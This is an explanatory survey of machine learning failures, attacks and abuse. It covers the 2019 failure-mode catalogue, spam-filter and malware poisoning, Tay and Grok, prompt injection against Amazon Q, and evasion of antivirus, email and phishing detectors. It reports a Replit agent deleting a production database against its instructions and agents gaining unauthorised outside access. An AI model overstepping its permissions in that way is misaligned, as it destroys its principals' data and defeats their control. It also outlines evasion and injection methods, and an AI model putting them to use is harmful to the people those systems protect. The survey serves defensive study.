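# Accidental AI failures and real-world abuse, and how they shaped machine learning security

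## What separates a failure, an attack and an abuse

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Spam filters, face recognition, fraud detectors and chatbots all depend on it, and such systems have been involved in many cases where people were harmed. A failure occurs when a system gets something wrong without anyone intending it to. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system err, leak information or stop working. In a case of abuse, the system works as its makers intended, but someone uses it to defraud or humiliate another person.

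A failure, an attack or an abuse becomes an incident when it causes harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, which counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Because the harm can be indirect, the definition covers fraud committed with a cloned voice, even if the cloning software worked as intended. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss.

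### How a model learns, and what there is to protect

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), written for a legal audience, describes two stages in the life of a model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model on data until it does well at some objective, such as detecting fraud. During inference, the finished model makes predictions about new data, such as bank statements it was not trained on. Training takes far more examples than a research team could label by hand, so developers often collect them from image searches, volunteers or the behaviour of users. A stranger can therefore influence a model through either its training data or the data it is given at inference. Language models, which power today's chatbots, go through the same two stages. They are trained on a very large body of text and then generate text in reply to a prompt.

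Security engineers sort what they protect under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines these terms for machine learning systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, the algorithm and the model. Integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can access it.

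Experiments collected by the same authors illustrate the basic attacks. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. In one experiment, researchers added noise to an X-ray image, and the model's reading changed from normal to abnormal. Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. In an experiment with a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. Model stealing means rebuilding someone else's model from its answers. Researchers used 1,150 queries to copy a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML, in about ten minutes or less.

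Prompt injection came later, with language models. It is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend, and it is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration by the researcher Rehberger against Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses. Injected text caused Q to produce a link that would have sent the chat history to the attacker's server if the user clicked on it.

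An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or email. If a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it might read and edit the files, run the tests and try again if they fail. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) stress two consequences for security: an agent can affect the operating system and the services connected to it, and harmless-looking text can become an attack several steps after the agent reads it.

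### The seventeen failure modes of 2019

By 2019 researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning, and engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up. That November, Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which put attacks and accidents into one catalogue. Teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments tried out an early version. The final version lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones.

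| Intentional failure | What the attacker does | What it compromises | Violates traditional access or authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion) | Alters a query to get the desired response | Integrity | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | Integrity | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
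| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| Reprogramming | Turns the system to a task its makers never gave it | Integrity, availability | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Makes an object, such as special eyewear, that fools the model | Integrity | No |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
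| Backdoor | Trains a model to misbehave on a secret trigger | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary bug in the surrounding code | All three | Yes |

Unintentional failures involve no attacker. In reward hacking, a system earns the reward its designers specified without doing what they wanted. A side effect is damage a system does while pursuing its goal, as when a robot told to move a box knocks over a vase. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets later. In one simulation, software that had learned to avoid lava failed to do so after researchers moved the lava slightly. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that a model happens to get wrong, and common corruptions include fog, noise and changes in brightness. The last category is incomplete testing. For example, developers may test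 a car against a doctored stop sign but forget that the wind can blow a stop sign down.

In their catalogue, Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This definition fits reward hacking well but fits a misread photograph of a foggy road badly, since nothing about the reading is correct. Nearly all the catalogue's examples are laboratory experiments, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Microsoft nevertheless used it as the basis for guidance for its own engineers.

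### Attacks without a break-in

Seven of the eleven attacks have a "No" in the last column, for much the same reason. Someone who steals a model through its public interface, for example, has an account, sends permitted kinds of queries and receives the answers any customer would. The attacker doesn't have to crack a password or gain special privileges, and does wrong only by using the combined answers to copy the model.

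This was awkward for engineers because much of traditional security consists of keeping unauthorised people out. When Siva Kumar and colleagues showed failure modes to software developers and lawyers, their listeners often translated them into attacks they already knew, such as data theft. That leads to the wrong defence, since tighter passwords do nothing against an altered X-ray that arrives through the proper channel. Even the taxonomy's own definition of integrity fits evasion poorly, because it stresses who may modify the system, while an evasion attacker modifies only the input. Qi and colleagues give a definition that fits better, in which a system has integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation.

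The seven-to-four split is a judgement, though, and the authors hedge both sides of it. They write that it "feels like" the attacker is not misusing the system, and they allow that a malicious provider may have broken no access rule if the contract let it see the data. Poisoning is the most doubtful "No". That answer fits a system that learns from whatever the public sends it, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016, but someone who wanted to corrupt a hospital's dosing records would probably have to break into a system first.

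Lawyers had a related problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, which is largely about access without authorisation. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, by Calo and colleagues, considers whether someone who alters a real stop sign so that a driverless car takes it for a speed limit has hacked the car. Three of the group had already shown that they could fool a classifier of the kind found in such cars in this way. The paper found the answer unclear and saw problems with both a narrow and a broad reading of the law. A reading broad enough to cover the altered sign might also cover people who wear make-up to foil face recognition.

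In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) thought prosecutors could argue that the stickers on the sign were damaging code transmitted to a computer, in this case the car. A company's terms of service might fill gaps in the statute, since some courts treated a breach of terms as exceeding authorised access. The researchers were less hopeful about model stealing, because copyright protects a program's code and not its function. A rebuilt model that does the same job would probably not infringe copyright.

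The Supreme Court has since limited liability for violating terms of service. In 2021, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) explains, it held that a person does not gain "unauthorized access" merely by using information in a way the terms forbid, if that person may otherwise access it. The same report says that someone who taped over a stop sign and injured bystanders might be hard to prosecute under the Act. People who look for weaknesses, however, could face legal risk. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warns that testing the security of any operational system potentially violates the Act, and the Justice Department did not tell its attorneys to decline cases against good-faith security research until 2022.

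### Safety, security and the limits of intent

Older industries distinguish safety from security. Qi and colleagues say safety is about the harm a system might do to the world around it, while security is about protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem, and a person who corrupts the car's training data is a security problem. Aviation has separate rules and staff for maintaining aircraft and for screening passengers. The distinction is partly a convention of language, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas, and nuclear negotiators had to specify which one they meant.

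*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead separates the two by intent, with safety guarding against unintentional harm and security against intentional harm. The two tests usually agree, but they can give different results for abuse. When a swindler clones a voice with a commercial tool, the test of intent treats it as a security matter because the harm is deliberate. The older test treats it as a safety matter because nobody has attacked the tool and the harm runs outward to the victim. The 2019 catalogue does not include this kind of case.

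People who classify incidents still need a rule, and many begin with intent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, first sorts each one by who drove it. Fabricated content that a person used as a weapon goes under deliberate misuse, for example, while content that was simply wrong goes under system failure. Sorting by intent works for describing an event afterwards, but it is a much weaker guide to how bad the damage will be or what would have prevented it.

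*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent's instructions had repeatedly ruled out any changes, and there was no attacker. If the agent had instead deleted the database because a stranger had planted an instruction in a file it read, the loss would have been the same. The most obvious precaution would also be the same, which is to withhold permission to delete production data. Engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a person or program gets only the access its task needs.

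It can also be impossible to tell at the time whether anyone intends harm. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines deployed systems with millions of users and points out that defenders struggle to know whether a model has met new but genuine input or is under attack. The paper recommends starting with a threat model, which it describes as an account of who might want to abuse a system, what they can do and how they might do it. A threat model limited to hostile people would have left out the Replit deletion, so it must also cover what could go wrong without an attacker and what the system itself can access.

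Qi and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a fault that occurs by accident only once in a million times. Safety engineers can minimise the average loss over the inputs they expect, so a filter that prevents most accidental failures is worth having. Security engineers try to minimise the largest loss that an adversary could cause, which game theorists call a minimax problem. A single reliable way round the filter may leave it nearly worthless for that purpose. A long record without accidents is therefore poor evidence that a system will withstand an attack.

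### Victim, instrument or actor

Motives are hard to establish, so it helps to ask separately what part the AI system played. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), does this by recording which entity caused an event separately from whether it was intentional. A simpler scheme from criminology, in Hayward and Maas's *Artificial intelligence and crime* (2021), distinguishes crimes against AI, with AI and by AI. The division also works where no crime has taken place. A poisoned model is a target, a voice cloner used by a swindler is a tool, and the Replit agent itself acted.

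For a long time, AI as an actor was mostly a forecast. In January 2026, *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), written for the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, still described crimes by autonomous systems as an "anticipated evolution". Later that year, Pustozerova and colleagues cited incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It is unsettled whether a court would find that a crime was committed in these incidents, and by whom.

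The roles can overlap. An assistant that leaks files because of a planted email is both the attacker's victim and the sender of the files. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, had to choose one role for each of the 487 records in their registry. They coded 380 as cases where the agent acted, 69 where the AI was the target and 36 where a human acted on its output, and marked 113 as debatable. The 36 are not a count of abuse, because that category also covers people who innocently trust a wrong answer, and the registry leaves out deepfakes.

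They also separated realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from weaknesses that somebody had only demonstrated. Realized harm occurred in 87 of the 92 records with no adversary, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Accidents tend to become public because they have hurt someone, whereas researchers publish weaknesses in the hope of preventing harm, so these counts don't show that accidents are more dangerous than attacks.

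## Chatbots and filters corrupted by their users' input

Many machine learning systems keep learning after their release, and much of their new training data comes from their users. A spam filter, for example, sorts incoming messages, and people correct its mistakes by pressing a "spam" or "not spam" button. The developer adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the filter, which then sorts everybody's mail, including that of people who have never pressed either button. This helps the filter keep up with new kinds of spam, but it also gives every user a little influence over what reaches other people's inboxes.

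A chatbot that learns from its conversations has a similar loop. But users can also influence a chatbot's replies without changing the model. It may repeat a sentence because someone told it to, or pick up its tone from earlier messages in the conversation. In those cases, another user who starts a new conversation should notice nothing. If the model has learned from the bad input, other users may get bad output too. Only this last case is poisoning, and it needs different defences from the others.

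### False reports and the spam filter

Suppose a spam filter learns from users' reports and gives each word a score equal to the share of spam among the messages that contain it. One word appears in 1,000 messages, of which 900 are spam, so its score is 0.90. Spammers who want to use the word then report 2,000 more messages containing it as legitimate. The filter now counts 900 spam messages out of 3,000, and the word's score falls to 0.30.

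The developer could give less weight to reports from accounts the filter has no data on. If each of these counts as one twentieth of an ordinary report, the 2,000 false reports count as 100. The score is then 900 divided by 1,100, or about 0.82, so the word still counts as a strong sign of spam.

Spammers have tried the same trick on Gmail. In Google's account, *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as not spam. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how far any of them moved the filter or whether more spam got through, so the attempts show only that spammers thought the method worth trying. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so skewing one part would not necessarily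 have let a message in.

Bursztein's first recommendation was to stop a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each further report from the same user. If the 2,000 reports in the invented example came from 20 accounts and the filter accepted five from each, it would count 100 reports, and the score would again be 0.82. The spammers could get round the cap by using 400 accounts, so its value depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. Bursztein noted that the industry's limits on how much each account or address may do had helped to create a busy black market in both.

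These defences also make it harder for honest users to correct the filter. Suppose it blocks messages when the word's score is above 0.50. At full weight, it takes 800 "not spam" reports to lower the score from 0.90 to 0.50. At one twentieth of that weight, it takes 16,000. The developer wants this if the reports are false, but just as many are needed if they are true and the filter has been blocking, say, a small clinic's appointment reminders. The clinic may never have enough patients to correct the mistake. A filter can reduce the problem by applying each person's correction to their own mailbox immediately and discounting only its effect on everyone else.

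Other defences check the retrained model instead of the people who sent the reports. Developers can run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and compare the results. A word whose score had dropped from 0.90 to 0.30 would stand out. Bursztein also suggested a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that a new classifier must judge correctly before release. But the comparison may never catch an attacker who moves the score a little at each retraining, and the golden dataset doesn't test for spam that nobody has added to it. A genuine change in people's mail can also look like an attack, in which case honest users wait longer for a better filter.

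The feedback loop can also harm innocent people if a service punishes whatever its users complain about. Bursztein recounted that in 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. He advised checking whether feedback is authentic, and combining it with other signals, before penalising anyone. These checks also delay action on genuine complaints, including reports of harassment.

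### Mutated ransomware on a malware-sharing platform

Antivirus companies also improve their detectors using suspicious files that strangers upload to platforms such as VirusTotal. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case from 2020 in which someone seems to have abused this arrangement.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived on the platform within a short time. They contained equivalent strings of text, their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same compile time, which normally shows when a developer built the program. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants.

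Not all the variants could run, and MITRE wrote in an earlier version of the entry, on its *Case Studies Page*, that most would not. Several security companies still began to classify them as part of the ransomware family, and MITRE concluded that the variants had poisoned the training data for the companies' models.

The damage is harder to determine. Blocking a broken copy of ransomware hurts nobody, but a model trained on many such copies could give too much weight to features they share, and then block a harmless program or miss a working sample. MITRE reports neither outcome. Its entry lists the actor as unknown, dates the case only to the year and links to no public account of it, so outsiders can't check much. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt the companies' data, but may equally have been testing which variants antivirus products would miss. Bursztein described underground services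 that existed for that kind of test.

MITRE classifies the case as an incident, but it has no known victim, so it is better described as a possible poisoning attack. A company can take precautions similar to those for the spam filter, such as checking that a sample runs before training on it and counting a cluster of near-identical files as one. But criminals also release many similar files quickly during a real outbreak, and a company that counted them as one might be slower to protect its customers.

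### Was Tay poisoned?

Microsoft, which said it wanted to study conversation, released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Some were harmless fun, but others denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Microsoft took Tay offline. According to the Prindle Institute, the company later revived the bot by accident and shut it down again after more offensive tweets.

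Microsoft at first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", in a statement quoted by Ingram. It also blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", a phrase quoted by DW, the German broadcaster. On 25 March Microsoft apologised and took full responsibility. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". According to CNN (2016), Microsoft had cleaned and filtered the public data it started with, but did not seem to have applied the same filter to what Tay learned afterwards.

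Many people concluded that users had poisoned Tay's training data. MIT Technology Review wrote the day after the launch that Tay had learned from a mass of nasty tweets and produced more of the same. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* later listed the case as "Tay Poisoning" and described how users had exploited the loop between Tay's conversations and its training data.

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would tweet back whatever the user wrote next. The technology site The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copied this way, though some of the stranger ones were unprompted. Its report is preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about harm from AI. Copying a tweet doesn't require the model to have learned anything, though the tweet can still hurt the people it insults.

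A software developer writing on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day in more detail. The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board began at 11 a.m. For almost six hours, its members baited the bot more or less at random, which amused them but, in the developer's view, did not corrupt it. At about 4.50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered the repeat command by accident. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan for using it, with proof that it worked. The developer suspected the command was left over from testing and that ordinary quality checks should have removed it before the launch.

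At first he believed that the repeated text also entered Tay's training data, which would have made it poisoning. He then looked for cases where Tay had reused such text later, found none, and withdrew the claim. This is the best public test of the poisoning theory, but it is weak because he worked from tweets and screenshots after Microsoft had begun deleting the evidence and, as he acknowledged, had no access to Tay's code.

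A user asked Tay an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais, and its answer brought in Hitler. This exchange is the main evidence that Tay learned from the trolls. In 2019, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum used it as an example of Tay repeating, unprompted, language that they had taught it. The developer on Exploring Possibility Space confirmed that no repeat command came before the reply. However, he thought it looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text and had muddled atheism, totalitarianism and Gervais. The tweet alone can't show which explanation is right. Microsoft could have found out by asking a copy of Tay from the morning the same question, or by tracing the answer to particular messages in its logs.

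MITRE's account of the attack combines the two mechanisms, saying that the attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, according to the steps reproduced in PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy. This is very close to the claim the developer had withdrawn for lack of evidence. The repeat command clearly accounts for many of the worst tweets. Learning may account for some of the rest, but so may leading questions and the ordinary limitations of a 2016 chatbot. Although the attack is well documented, there is therefore little documentation that it poisoned Tay's data.

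Other chatbots did pick up bad language from their users. Anthony Garvan's game *Bot or Not?* (2014) paired players with either a person or a bot that learned from earlier conversations. NDTV reported that the bot went wrong after the game became popular on the discussion site Reddit. Another developer, quoted on Exploring Possibility Space, found that his bot had turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. Using his logs, which the public could not see, he traced the problem to one especially hateful user. He left the bot running, and months later it still produced the occasional racist remark.

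The remedy depends on the explanation. Filtering what Tay learned and removing its repeat command would each have addressed only one cause, while checking each tweet before Tay sent it could have caught offensive tweets from either source. Microsoft had built in a few similar safeguards, including prepared answers about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Such rules cover only subjects someone has anticipated, and they give a canned reply even to people who ask sincerely.

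### Grok and its own instructions

Nine years later, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler on the same social network, by then renamed X. Grok replies to people who tag it in their posts. On 8 July 2025 it published a series of antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traced some of them to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

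Grok also insulted Turkey's president, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk. eWeek reported that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and that a court restricted access to Grok's content.

Musk at first attributed much of the behavior to users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI later gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company said, it had updated code that supplied Grok with instructions. The update restored old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and they stayed in force for 16 hours.

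To find out which instructions mattered, xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts and watching how the behaviour changed. They blamed three passages, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these passages together made Grok match the hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

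This explanation comes from the company responsible, which did the tests itself, but the timing supports it, since the worst replies appeared within a day of the update. Czopek found another possible cause in Grok's published instructions. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told the bot not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told her that Grok's training data included posts from X and that a single sentence of instructions could fundamentally change a chatbot's replies. Training on X could explain why Grok could write such replies, and the instructions could explain why it wrote so many that day.

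Grok's failure is best described as one that began without an attacker and that trolls then made worse. Under xAI's explanation, a hateful post could trigger the failure even if its author had never thought about the chatbot, and Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Tay's repeat command, by contrast, did nothing until someone used it. Trolls did bait Grok, and some users asked questions designed to get a vile answer. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* category covers adversaries who manipulate what a model reads, including the earlier messages in a thread.

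The defences for a spam filter would have helped very little here, because giving less weight to new accounts does not fix a fault in the company's instructions. The closest equivalent to Bursztein's golden dataset would be a fixed set of hostile threads on which staff test every change before release. xAI already had reason to be careful, since in May 2025 Grok had started to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to publish them and to stop employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, a software update brought in the old instructions.

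xAI removed them and released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Within a week it had a related problem, which xAI described in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). If someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the internet. The search turned up a viral meme about the earlier posts, and Grok 4 could then give its name as "MechaHitler". The chatbot's old output had come back to it as a search result, with no retraining and no attacker. xAI changed the instructions again and published the details.

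## Malware, phishing and face detectors that people learned to evade

Evasion changes the input to a model without changing the model. Security products are an obvious target because criminals make no money from a virus that antivirus software deletes, or from a phishing page (a fake website built to steal passwords) that the browser blocks.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector first extracts features, which are properties it can measure. A program's features might include its size, the functions it calls and the text inside it. The model combines the features into a score, and the product blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless files. Customers dislike false alarms, so companies tend to set the threshold high and accept that some attacks will get through.

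Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, described how one security company detects phishing pages. Its detector compares each page with the genuine websites of well-known brands. A page passes if it is identical to a genuine one or has little resemblance to any of them. A page that closely resembles a genuine one without being identical is probably imitating the brand, so the detector classes it as phishing. Pages with a moderate resemblance go to a queue for human analysts, whose verdicts the company uses to improve the detector.

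An attacker who can see a detector's scores doesn't need to know how the model works to evade it. Suppose a phishing page scores 0.91 and the threshold for blocking is 0.80. The phisher blurs the logo and the score falls to 0.84. Changing the background has no effect, so he crops the logo instead, which lowers the score to 0.77. If the detector returned only "block" or "allow", he would learn less from each attempt, but he could still keep trying until a page passed.

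An attacker who has the model itself can replace this trial and error with calculation. The gradient shows how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so the attacker can alter the parts that affect the score most. Researchers call an input altered to produce a wrong answer an adversarial example, and much of their work concerns examples computed from gradients. Attacks documented outside the laboratory tend to start more simply. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), the attacker first finds some form of feedback that allows unlimited queries.

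A contest in 2021 showed how useful such feedback can be. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed its records in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages without changing how they looked, and seven detectors returned a phishing probability for every attempt. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners used only 320 queries, but they were two professionals who had watched their rivals' results and finished on the last of the 42 days. Someone working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably by automating most of the work. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the human effort an attack takes.

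### The arithmetic of cheap retries

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of the variants of a malicious file, and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches all of 500 variants is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so at least one gets through about 99.3 per cent of the time. A detector that catches 99.9 per cent would still miss at least one about 39 per cent of the time.

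The attempts are probably not independent, though, because variants of one file share most of their features. If the detector relies on something the attacker hasn't changed, it may catch all 500. The 1 per cent of misses might also consist of whole families of malware that the detector never recognises. An attacker with one such family would then succeed at the first attempt, while everyone else would fail 500 times, so 500 attempts would give the same 1 per cent chance of success as one. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who guesses blindly.

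Attackers can't always retry freely, either. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, described the four layers Facebook used against spam. The layers checked, in order, for automated activity, accounts that had gained access illegitimately, behaviour unlike that of normal users, and forbidden content. The first layer might stop someone who sent 500 variants in quick succession, and spammers usually couldn't tell which layer had blocked them.

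### Cylance's second model

Antivirus software gives attackers far more freedom, because anyone can install a copy and test files on it in private. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight, an Australian security firm, studied the antivirus product made by Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry. They read public material about the product and switched on its detailed logging, according to MITRE's *Case Studies Page*. This helped them work out which features improved or damaged a file's reputation. They also found a second model whose favourable verdicts overrode those of the main one.

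The second model was meant to prevent false alarms about legitimate software, and it strongly favoured files associated with a video game. The researchers added strings of text from the game to the end of malicious files and did not have to change the malware itself. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reported that this worked for over 83 per cent of the 384 files in Skylight's test. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that the bypass was universal and found a 50 per cent success rate in its internal tests.

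Skylight published its findings, without some details, before Cylance could fix the product. Cylance released a patch three days later. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the company added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In a post preserved in the AI Incident Database, Skylight said that the home edition was still exploitable and that it had been unable to verify the fix for businesses.

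The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the patch to stop the particular strings Skylight had used but doubted that it would stop every similar trick. The center thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from other fields, such as face recognition, where researchers had fooled neural networks, and it knew of no public evidence on whether the same was true of file structure. It advised developers to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

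Researchers demonstrated this bypass, and none of these accounts reports that a criminal used it, though one with little skill could have. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call it a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a spammer adds words common in legitimate mail. Researchers had described that attack in 2005.

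### Proofpoint's visible scores

Proofpoint sells a system that protects companies' email. The system put its model's scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. The researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the model. They could then test as many emails as they liked on the copy without sending anything to Proofpoint. They used what they learned to write malicious emails that received favourable scores from the real system. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

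Limiting queries would have done little once the researchers had their copy. Keeping the scores out of emails that outsiders could read would have helped more, although administrators may want them there to find out why a message was blocked. Without scores, an attacker with a mailbox behind the filter could still see which messages arrived, but he would have much less information to build a copy with. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* mentions no fix by Proofpoint. It also mentions no victim, so this too is a demonstrated weakness rather than a known attack.

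### A fake camera for a face-verification service

Criminals defrauded a face-verification service in China. The service asked people opening an account to show their face to a phone's camera, and checked that the face was live. The attackers bought victims' identity information and photographs, along with cheap phones running modified versions of Android. They used software to turn a still photograph into a video of the face blinking. When the service requested the phone's camera feed, a "virtual camera" app supplied the video instead, so the attackers could open an account in the victim's name.

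The face in the video really did belong to the named person, so nobody had to calculate a change that would make the model mistake one face for another. The deception was about the video's source. Training the model to resist adversarial examples would therefore have missed the main problem, which was that the service accepted a video feed from a phone under the attacker's control. The service needed a way to check that the phone and its software were genuine. MITRE's page does not record what the vendor changed.

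The same page describes an attack by MITRE's own red team on a commercial face-identification service, which was more mathematical and harder to carry out than the fraudsters' method. The team built a substitute model from open data, used it to design a patch, and got the service to mistake one person for another.

### What real phishers did

To find out how often criminals use computed attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They later said in a conference talk that they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The search was a weak test, because a journalist describing such an attack might use neither term.

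They then went to a security company whose commercial phishing detector used several image classifiers to compare logos, find login forms and assess how pages looked. They considered the 40 domains that phishers most often imitated. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two researchers looked through about 4,600 of these screenshots before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. They discarded the rest as pages that merely differed from anything in the training data, for example because a company had adopted a new logo.

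The two then examined the 100 pages in detail and counted the tactics on each:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo image | 13 |
| Different logo image | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or tiled forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
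| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Many of these tactics interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers had used such tricks for decades. None requires computing a gradient, and a phisher could have made most of the changes by hand in a few minutes.

They may also have made the pages less convincing. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked 470 people to judge whether pages were genuine. Those who saw pages from this same set of 100 recognised them more easily than ordinary phishing pages. But when the researchers made four kinds of evasive page themselves, three deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did. The fourth kind, which had added typing errors, was clearly easier to recognise.

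The participants knew that they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants about the phishing, and found that some well-made evasive pages fooled most of them, including IT experts. A phisher who alters a page crudely can lose some victims, but may avoid this by altering it carefully.

### Do companies need robust models?

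Raff and colleagues argued in 2025 that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one that an attacker cannot easily force into a wrong answer. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they don't use weak clues that are helpful but easy to fake.

Their argument rests partly on a calculation. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy a robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the normal model, that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. If we ignore the cost of training, the two models are equally good when *z* = *A* × *p*.

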